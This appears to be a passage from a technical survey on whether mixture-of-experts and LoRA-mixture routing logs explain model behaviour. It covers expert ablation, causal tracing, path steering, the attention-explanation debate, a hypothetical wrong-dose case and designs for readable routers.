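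In a second test, the researchers blocked an expert and let the router select again from the rest. Blocking an expert for time words cut the probability of those words by 34 per cent, and blocking one for place words cut theirs by 23 per cent. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts.

Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is weak evidence that the targeted effects are specific. The router uses at most about a dozen of the 1,024 experts for a token, so a random expert was almost certainly inactive already. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would have been a fairer control. Rewriting the place expert's output vector gave better evidence, because it cut the probability of place words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and left control prompts unchanged.

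### Restoring a fact through one expert

A researcher can damage the input and see which expert's output repairs the answer, instead of removing an expert from a working model. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did this with facts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. After "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", for example, a model should give "Virginia" a higher score than "Milan". They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which weakened this preference. Then they restored parts of the undamaged computation at the last token.

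To restore a single expert, they subtracted its update on the noisy input from its update on the clean input and added the difference to the layer's output. They kept each run's route fixed and counted an expert's update as zero in any run where the router had not selected it.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and 128 others to test the choice. Restoring the whole routed block at layer 44 raised the preference for the true answer by 0.90 logits. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, while the other active experts averaged 0.02. Expert 69 also had a larger effect than experts with similar gate weights. Its advantage was smaller, at 0.19, when all updates were scaled to the same length. Using the expert's update from a different fact did not help, so the update carried information about the specific fact. Restoring this expert never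 brought the true answer back to first place among all possible next words.

Mixtral gave a different result. At the chosen layer, the selected expert repaired the answer less well than the other expert active on the same prompt, but the pair the router chose did better than random pairs by 0.30 logits. A routing log for Mixtral may therefore identify a pair of experts that matters for a fact without showing that either one stores it. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, like many LoRA mixtures, while Qwen3 has 128, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the number of experts.

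These experiments test what an expert contributes on the route the router chose. The expert's clean update depends on a clean hidden state, which may already contain the fact, so another expert might have passed it on just as well if the router had selected that expert.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

Ye and colleagues found that tokens with similar uses follow similar paths through several layers. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether forcing a token onto such a path changes what the model writes. They ran tokens typical of each target through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted the expert that most often ranked first at each layer. During generation, they added 8 to that expert's logit in a band of middle layers, and the router selected the other seven experts as usual. As a control, they gave the same bias to one random expert per layer.

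The clearest effect came from the colon that declares a type in Python code. The model normally follows it with a type such as "float". When Athmaram and colleagues forced the model onto the path of colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters it wrote, compared with 2% on a random path. Some outputs, such as "188108824081", were not times, so the path seems to promote digits in general more than clock times.

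Routing the model along a path for religion changed its word probabilities but hardly changed the text it produced. Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so the model could not score well by repeating the words used to build it. The total probability of a list of religion words rose to 0.83 per cent, about seven times its value on a random path. The total for a second list, which they had not used to build the path, rose about twelvefold.

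They explain the difference by saying that once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. This supports the explanation for digits, but the result for religion may not need it, because with a probability of 0.83 per cent at every step, only about 15 per cent of 20-token continuations would contain a religion word even if the steering worked perfectly.

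Of nine concepts, only three responded to the changed route, religion and money strongly and law weakly. Routing along the path for nature lowered the probability of nature words and raised that of religion words. The experts that a category's tokens use most often therefore do not always promote that category.

A bias this large also increases the selected expert's gate weight. With a bias of 6, the target expert already ranked first at every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46. Only the gate weights had changed, so a log of top-ranked experts would look the same in both cases. An expert that ranks first without a bias has a weight of about 0.42 in this model. The bias raised that to about 0.96, which left 0.04 for the other seven experts together. Part of the effect could therefore come from almost removing the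 other experts' contributions.

Athmaram and colleagues addressed this problem by making the router include the religion expert at several set weights, then repeating the test with a random expert. At a weight of 0.42 (0.55 after renormalisation), the religion expert raised religion words to 3.45 times their unsteered probability, although the uncertainty was large (95 per cent interval 1.44 to 9.82) and the effect on the second word list was not significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts (0.27 after renormalisation), it had no effect. The random expert did not raise religion words above their normal level at any weight. In the main experiment, experts matched on selection frequency or output size did not reproduce the effect either. So the choice of expert matters, but the expert needs a large weight to have a visible effect.

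The same bias can also act differently in different models. OLMoE does not renormalise its gate weights, so the bias raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the share of digits stayed at 0.04. When Athmaram and colleagues rescaled the weights to their normal total, the share of digits rose to 0.28, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

They also tried the reverse, removing one target expert that the router had selected by itself. This lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a control expert did, but the interval, from a loss of 0.62 to a gain of 0.04, includes zero. For clock times, the model already gave the answer a probability of 99.98 per cent, so the test had little chance of detecting a drop. Forcing a whole path can produce a behaviour, but these tests have not shown that any single expert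 on it is necessary. Removing the whole path would be a fairer test of necessity.

Smaller changes to the logits can improve a model, which suggests that its natural route is not always the best. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified experts that three models selected much more often on English maths or medical texts than on general text, then promoted them in the middle layers while the models answered questions in other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they raised the logits of 22 of the 6,144 experts by half the standard deviation of each token's logits. Average maths accuracy over ten languages rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent. Gains across the three models ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points, while random changes or changes in other layers made the models worse. The researchers tuned the method separately for each model, so part of the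 gain may come from choosing the best settings.

This result is compatible with the audit by Engmann and colleagues, which took its selection ratios from one general set of texts. Bandarkar and colleagues used the difference between an expert's ratios on two kinds of text. Comparing use between tasks helps to find experts worth promoting for one of them, even though an expert's overall use may reveal little about its importance.

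### Later routers respond

Changing the route at one layer alters the hidden states that later routers receive. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this complicates the effects of swapping experts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one at up to three layers, for the last token of a multiple-choice question. They then recorded how the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer changed.

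Running every possible swap takes a lot of compute, so researchers often predict the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small, smooth changes. These predictions fail when a later router is close to a tie, because a tiny change can then switch experts and make the output jump.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the swaps while holding the later choices of expert fixed. The average error of the gradient method fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 logits in Qwen and from 0.12 to 0.001 in Gemma. The effects kept more than 90 per cent of their average size. Later switches of expert therefore contributed little to the size of a typical effect but caused nearly all the errors in predicting it.

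The paper's own method estimates the effect of the later switches from expert outputs and router scores recorded in the original run, and adds that estimate to a gradient-based prediction. It reduced the error, compared with the best gradient method, by 60 to 63 per cent on three sets of questions in Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent in Gemma. For now, it takes more computation than running the swaps.

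Combined swaps also had effects that the single swaps did not predict. Xu and colleagues measured each swap separately and added up the effects, but this identified only 69 per cent of the five most influential combinations in Qwen and 77 per cent in Gemma. An experiment that changes one layer at a time can therefore miss influential combinations.

### The missing experiment on LoRA experts

We found no comparable test on a trained mixture of LoRA experts, whether by removing or swapping single experts, biasing the logits or routing at random. Papers on LoRA mixtures report "ablations" of the router, but these usually compare separately trained models. Shi and colleagues replaced their router with a standard one, which had to be trained before it could route anything, and HydraLoRA without its router was also a new training run. In both cases, the experts could adapt to the change. *Score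 the Update* compares router scores with the usefulness of LoRA experts in a trained model and reports a rank correlation of only 0.22 for an ordinary router, but it estimates usefulness from gradients rather than by removing experts.

The closest evidence comes from Molavi and colleagues, who tested two kinds of routing with the same frozen LoRA experts. One system chose an expert for every token, and the other used a small text classifier to choose one expert for the whole prompt. Average accuracy on five tasks was nearly the same, at 72.1 per cent for token routing and 72.8 for prompt routing on a 3-billion-parameter model, and 79.8 and 79.9 on an 8-billion-parameter model. When a prompt combined a maths problem with a reading question, prompt routing did slightly better on the maths (61.6 against 59.0) but much worse on the reading (63.9 against 73.0).

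These figures suggest that choosing experts token by token makes little difference when a prompt belongs to one domain, as long as the right expert is in use. The comparison is confounded, because the token-routed system also had a trained adapter in its attention layers. The experts had also each learned one task separately, so the result provides little evidence about jointly trained experts, whose roles are known only from their routing.

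A proper test would take a finished, jointly trained mixture such as MixLoRA and change only its route. The frozen model keeps running throughout. With the other gate weights fixed, swapping expert i for expert j changes a matrix's output by:

gᵢ(BⱼAⱼ − BᵢAᵢ)x

The frozen part, Wx, does not appear. The change is small if the gate weight is small, if the two experts do much the same for this token, or if both updates are tiny. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would first switch off all the routed LoRA experts and measure how much performance they add. The effect of a changed route can then be expressed as a share of that:

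share lost = (normal score − score on changed route) / (normal score − score without the experts)

If accuracy on maths is 60 per cent normally, 40 per cent without the experts and 58 per cent after a swap, the swap loses a tenth of the accuracy the experts add. Comparing the drop with the experts' contribution is useful because two points might look negligible when the frozen part of the model provides most of the accuracy. MixLoRA's experts include the frozen feed-forward block, so to measure accuracy without the experts, the researcher must switch off only their low-rank updates.

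The next step is to use one set of texts to find the expert most strongly associated with maths at each layer, then swap it for another expert on new texts while keeping the gate weights unchanged. As a control, the researcher would swap out an expert with similar gate weights and updates of similar norm but no association with maths. The researcher would also test both swaps on another subject, such as medicine. If the experts have different functions, the first swap should reduce performance on maths more than the second, and the difference should shrink or reverse on medicine.

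Qiu and colleagues often found that one LoRA had nearly all the gate weight in MixLoRA's deeper layers. Removing any of the others there would probably do nothing, so the swap has to target the dominant one.

Two broader changes would test the router as a whole. Randomly shuffling each token's gate weights among the experts would show whether it matters which expert acts. Fixing each expert's gate weight at its average would turn the mixture into an ordinary LoRA and test whether routing needs to vary between tokens. For each change, the researcher should measure both the model's error on fixed reference answers and the accuracy of the answers it generates, then repeat the runs with later routes held fixed.

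In a small mixture where a layer selects two of eight experts, a researcher can run a token through all 28 possible pairs, keeping the weights of the first and second choice, and see how the router's own pair ranks. Most large models have too many possible sets for this test. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, selects eight of 128 experts, which gives about 1.4 trillion possible sets per layer.

If the routed experts improve performance a great deal but swapping or shuffling them barely reduces it, they are largely interchangeable, even if their selection ratios differ widely. If only the maths swap lowers performance, and only on maths tasks, then the claim that "expert 3 does maths" would be supported by an experiment as well as by the routing log.

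## Whether a routing pattern explains behaviour

Suppose a log shows that expert 3 had the highest gate weight while a model solved an equation, and a researcher concludes that the model got the answer because it used expert 3. This conclusion could mean any of four things, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | expert 3's parameters took part in the computation | a log of the run that produced the answer |
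| Association | the router tends to send equations to expert 3 | selection ratios on equations and on other text, with controls for token type and chance |
| Effect | the answer would have been different on another route | a rerun with the route changed |
| Mechanism | expert 3 carried out a particular step, such as moving a term across the equals sign | tests of what the expert responds to, what it adds and how later layers use it, which also rule out rival accounts |

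A router log from a single text supports a claim about which experts contributed to the output, and logs from many texts can support an association between a routing pattern and a behaviour. Saying that the model behaved a certain way because of its routing implies that the routing had a causal effect or was part of the mechanism.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw similar distinctions using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers association. The middle rung covers the effect of changing part of the model, usually averaged over many prompts. The top rung covers whether a change would have altered the output for one particular prompt. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers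 on the internal workings of models, and found that about half could be read as going beyond their evidence. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording as well as reasoning.

The difference between the upper two rungs matters for routing because averages can hide effects on single answers. If removing an expert corrects 50 answers and makes 50 others wrong, average accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers changed.

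Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. Single cases are easier to test in a language model than in a drug trial, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one expert removed. The result still depends on whether the researcher recomputes the later routing or keeps it fixed, and if the model picks its words at random, both runs need the same random numbers.

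### From the log to the explanation

The usual argument that a routing log explains a model's behaviour assumes that the log records which experts ran, that the selected expert has a stable role, that it performed that role on the token in question, and that the model would have behaved differently without it.

The premise about the log is the safest, provided that the log comes from the run that produced the answer. Under top-k routing, an auditor can also use the log to rule out an expert's influence on the answer without running an experiment. The layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts only, so an unselected expert contributes nothing at that position, whatever its matrices A and B contain. If the routers never select a code adapter in any layer, for any token of the prompt or the answer, then deleting that adapter's matrices could not have changed the answer.

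This conclusion has limits. An expert that the router skips at one token may have acted on an earlier one, and attention can carry the result forward to the current token. An unselected expert's logit can also matter in designs that don't renormalise the gate weights. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, raising expert 3's logit to 0.9 would leave it unselected but lower expert 1's weight from 0.644 to 0.571. An expert's absence can also explain a mistake that the expert would have prevented. A LoRA mixture's routing log also leaves out the frozen matrices and any adapters without a router, which act on every token.

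The evidence for stable roles is weaker. Lasy and colleagues had to describe each full-size expert by a combination of features, and Ye and colleagues found more consistent meanings in paths than in single experts. Even very simple experts can have mixed roles. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes its rank-1 experts as having a single meaning by construction, since each reads from one direction of the hidden state and writes to one. But only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts had one clear category among the ten words they promote most, and 65 per cent were moderately mixed.

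Another 8 per cent of the experts responded to one kind of token and promoted another, such as those that responded to verb stems and promoted word endings. Someone with only the routing log might call such an expert a verb expert, although it promotes word endings.

A role also describes what an expert does across many tokens, so the expert may have done something else on the token in question. One way to check is to multiply the expert's update for that token by the matrix that turns final hidden states into word scores. This shows which words the update would favour if later layers left it unchanged. The check is most informative near the end of the model, where fewer layers remain to alter the update.

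The researcher must also read the right row of the log. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the route logged for the token "50" was used to predict the token after "50". A display that colours each word of an answer by the expert logged for that word is therefore off by one token.

Testing the last premise, that the behaviour would have differed, requires an intervention. Engmann and colleagues found no usage statistic that reliably predicted which expert's removal would do harm. In a LoRA mixture, a quick first test is to switch off all the routed updates and rerun the prompt. If the rest of the model gives the same answer, the experts as a group were not necessary for it.

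Forcing a path, as Athmaram and colleagues did, shows only that the path can produce a behaviour, so it can't replace this test. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that something is necessary because it is sufficient, since other parts of a model may be able to produce the same behaviour.

### The debate about attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument over attention weights from 2019. It mostly concerned small text classifiers, which, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, have a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. Such a classifier reads a text with a recurrent network, which produces a hidden state hₜ for each word, and then takes a weighted average:

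h = Σ αₜhₜ

The attention weights αₜ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The formula resembles the one for a mixture of LoRA experts, with words in place of experts. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their weights and presented the coloured text as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both. For the first, they compared attention with gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets with recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler network that processed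 each word separately. They suggest that the correlation is lower with recurrent networks because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. If so, a high weight on the state for "waste" can also reflect information from other words.

Changing the attention weights often had little effect on the prediction. One model gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with high attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. Changing the weights did alter some predictions, notably for hospital records that the model classed as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words decide these cases.

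*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied the same tests to hospital notes and likewise concluded that one can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that computes them. A fairer comparison would use a complete model that makes the same predictions with different attention.

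They tried to train such rivals and succeeded for some tasks, though with less extreme weights. They then tested whether the rivals' weights were equally informative by using them in a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, the classifier's F1 score was 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with a rival's and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the rival's weights worked just as well.

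Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models whose attention weights were always equal. These models scored 0.960 and 0.934 on two news-classification tasks, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for models with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both tasks from the debate over whether attention explains predictions, because learned attention weights can hardly explain predictions that a model makes about as well without them.

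All these tests have counterparts for LoRA mixtures. The closest to the equal-weights test is training HydraLoRA without its router, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point. For the borrowed-weights test, a researcher could train new experts using the routes recorded from an old router and compare them with experts trained using shuffled routes. For the rival-model test, a researcher could train a second mixture to give the same outputs while using different experts.

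In an extreme case, a second router can give the same answers with different routing without any training. If a mixture's legal and medical adapters are exact copies, two routers that differ only in which of these adapters they choose will produce identical answers but different logs. Each log would accurately record which parameters ran, but the difference between the logs would explain nothing about the answers.

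Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that much of the confusion comes from mixing up plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who trusts a prediction that a defendant will reoffend when it comes with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Human approval can't establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A plot in which medical questions go to the "medical" expert looks right because readers expected it, which also makes it weak evidence.

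Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no explanation method will be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks or inputs. The diabetes records support this approach, since attention was a better guide to some predictions than to others. A routing log could be informative for answers that depend on one adapter but useless for those the frozen model would give without any adapter.

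Routing differs from attention in several ways, one of which favours routing as an explanation. Softmax attention never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, and even a word with a tiny weight can influence the hidden states of its neighbours, whereas top-k routing completely excludes some experts at each position. Jain and Wallace describe attention that selects only a few inputs as more promising, because those inputs are then responsible for the output by construction. This argument applies only partly to LoRA experts, because the selected experts are responsible for the routed correction and the frozen matrix supplies the rest of the output.

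Routing is harder to interpret than attention in other respects. Attention weights point to words, which a person can read, but gate weights point to matrices, whose roles the researcher still has to establish. The classifiers also had one set of attention weights per text and often a yes-or-no output. A LoRA mixture makes a routing decision for every token at every router, which makes it much easier to find a pattern that fits a given explanation.

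### A wrong dose

A hypothetical mixture has separately trained adapters for medicine, law, code and general text. Each of its 32 layers has one router, which selects two adapters per token. A user asks for the dose of a drug. The correct dose is 5 mg, but the model writes 50 mg. At the position just before the number, the medical adapter has the highest gate weight in 28 layers, with an average of 0.8.

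We can tell from the log alone that the medical adapter's parameters took part in predicting "50". If no router selected the code adapter for any token up to that point, we can also tell that its parameters took no part. This doesn't establish that the medical adapter caused the error. The frozen model might already have given 50 mg a higher probability than the correct dose, and the adapter might even have made the correct dose more likely.

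The next step is to compare this log with others. Suppose the adapter's average weight is 0.8 at the same position in 200 answers with correct doses, 0.8 in 50 answers with wrong doses, and 0.2 on text about other subjects. The router then associates the adapter with medicine, but the adapter's weight doesn't distinguish wrong doses from right ones. The high weight that suggested the adapter was at fault is normal for any question about a dose.

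If the weight were 0.9 for wrong doses and 0.7 for right ones, a high weight could help users spot errors. That wouldn't show that the weight causes errors, since rare drug names might both raise the weight and make errors more likely. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model works.

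An ablation tests the effect directly. The researcher removes the medical adapter's updates for every token up to the number, keeps the rest of the route fixed, and compares the probabilities of the two doses. Removing the updates only at the last position would leave the adapter's influence on the drug's name and the rest of the question in place. Three possible results are:

| Run | Probability of 50 mg | Probability of 5 mg | What it suggests |
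|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.25 | |
| Adapter removed, result A | 0.58 | 0.24 | the adapter made little difference to the dose |
| Adapter removed, result B | 0.10 | 0.70 | the adapter tipped the answer towards the wrong dose |
| Adapter removed, result C | 0.10 | 0.08 | the model needed the adapter to give either dose |

In result C, the wrong answer of 50 mg also becomes much less likely, so a researcher who recorded only its probability would mistake result C for result B. Result B also needs a control that replaces the adapter's updates with random vectors of the same length, to test whether any disturbance of that size corrects the dose.

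If result B holds under the control, we can conclude that the model would have preferred the correct dose on this prompt without the medical adapter's updates. This doesn't show whether the error comes from the router or the adapter. Suppose the researcher removes the adapter for all 250 questions, and 30 wrong doses become right while 90 right ones become wrong. Routing to the adapter was then generally right, and the adapter's content needs correcting.

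The mechanism would still be unknown. The adapter may have learned a misprint, confused two drugs with similar names, or mixed up units. To find out, the researcher could change the drug's name or the unit in the question, see which changes correct the dose, and search the adapter's training texts for the wrong figure.

Experiments on other mixture-of-experts models suggest that the result of the ablation would be hard to predict. In *Geometric Routing*, removing one rank-1 expert made "brain" much less likely in a sentence about a diagnosis. But in a model with full-size experts, Athmaram and colleagues could not reliably promote some subjects, including medicine, by forcing a path.

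### Routers built to be readable

Some researchers try to make the router itself easier to interpret. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* gives each full-size expert a trainable vector aᵢ, called a semantic anchor, and computes its logit as:

sᵢ = τ · cos(h, aᵢ)

The cosine measures how closely the hidden state h points in the anchor's direction, and τ controls how sharply routing concentrates on the closest anchors. The researchers compared this design with an ordinary linear router in small models with 256 experts per layer, using the same training and three seeds. The linear router had slightly lower perplexity under one training schedule (12.45 against 12.57), and the anchor router did under another (12.52 against 12.57).

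The anchors didn't make the experts more specialised. Three language models rated from 1 to 10 how well each expert's most characteristic tokens belonged together. Experts with anchors scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. With either router, the models classified about half of the experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation or word endings.

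The researchers credit the specialisation to their training recipe, which uses a loss to keep each expert's share of the tokens between a minimum and a maximum, excludes padding, and gradually increases the number of experts per token. Their measurements support this for the schedule of experts per token. Starting with two experts instead of one lowered a score for the similarity of an expert's tokens from about 0.36 to 0.33 under both routers, while switching routers changed the score by only 0.001.

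What the researchers claim for anchors is that anyone can trace a routing decision to a similarity score. But an ordinary router without a bias term allows nearly the same calculation, because its logit for expert i is:

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ| · |h| · cos(h, wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the expert's row in the router. The length of h is the same for every expert, so the ranking differs from a ranking by cosine only if the rows have different lengths. Anchors remove the effect of row length, but an anchor is still a list of numbers, and the researchers interpret it by looking at the tokens it attracts.

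Their own example shows uneven results. In a sentence about a film's release, the first layer sends "film" to an expert that mostly receives words such as "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95. It sends "positive" mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and "reviews" to one that receives hyphens, "und" and per cent signs. The similarity scores are equally exact in all three cases, but only in the first can a reader understand the reason for the choice. The researchers acknowledge that the computation inside each expert remains opaque. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a claim to be "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

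Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, designed a router that keeps a record of how earlier layers influenced its choice. They converted two small language models into mixtures in which each layer has 16 full-size experts, of which the router selects two, and one additional expert that always runs. Each token carries an extra vector of 128 numbers that only the routers read. Every layer adds an update to this vector, which contributes to the logits of later routers.

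Because the vector is the sum of its updates, its influence on a later choice splits exactly into one part per earlier layer. If three layers contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 to the gap between two experts' logits, the vector's total contribution is 0.7 in favour of the first expert. Javat and Kazakov call this record of contributions a routing ledger. The trained routers relied heavily on the vector. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6 per cent of decisions in one model and 69.9 per cent in the other.

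They then tested whether the largest entries in the ledger were also the most influential. For 96 routing decisions in each model, they removed each earlier update in turn, let the rest of the model run again, and measured how far the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one changed. They compared these effects with three ways of ranking the updates in advance:

| Ranking of earlier updates | Rank correlation with measured effect, SmolLM2 | Rank correlation with measured effect, Gemma |
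|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.187 | 0.341 |
| Contribution in the ledger | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Gradient multiplied by the update | 0.769 | 0.890 |

The ledger is an exact record, but in SmolLM2 it predicted the effects of removal poorly. An update can also act indirectly by changing which experts run in between, which changes the hidden states and updates that follow. The gradient accounts for some of these later effects. Javat and Kazakov therefore treat provenance, attribution and sensitivity to intervention separately, and state that the ledger is not a complete causal explanation of routing.

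The ledger also leaves out whatever reaches the router through the ordinary hidden state, and it covers only the choice of expert, which affects the answer indirectly. Removing the update with the largest ledger entry changed the model's next-word probabilities only slightly, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0016 in SmolLM2 and 0.0162 in Gemma. This kind of analysis doesn't require a special router. In matched models without the extra vector, an existing method that traces a router's input back to earlier layers had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the measured effects. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, because the method ranks the outputs of model components instead of updates to a vector.
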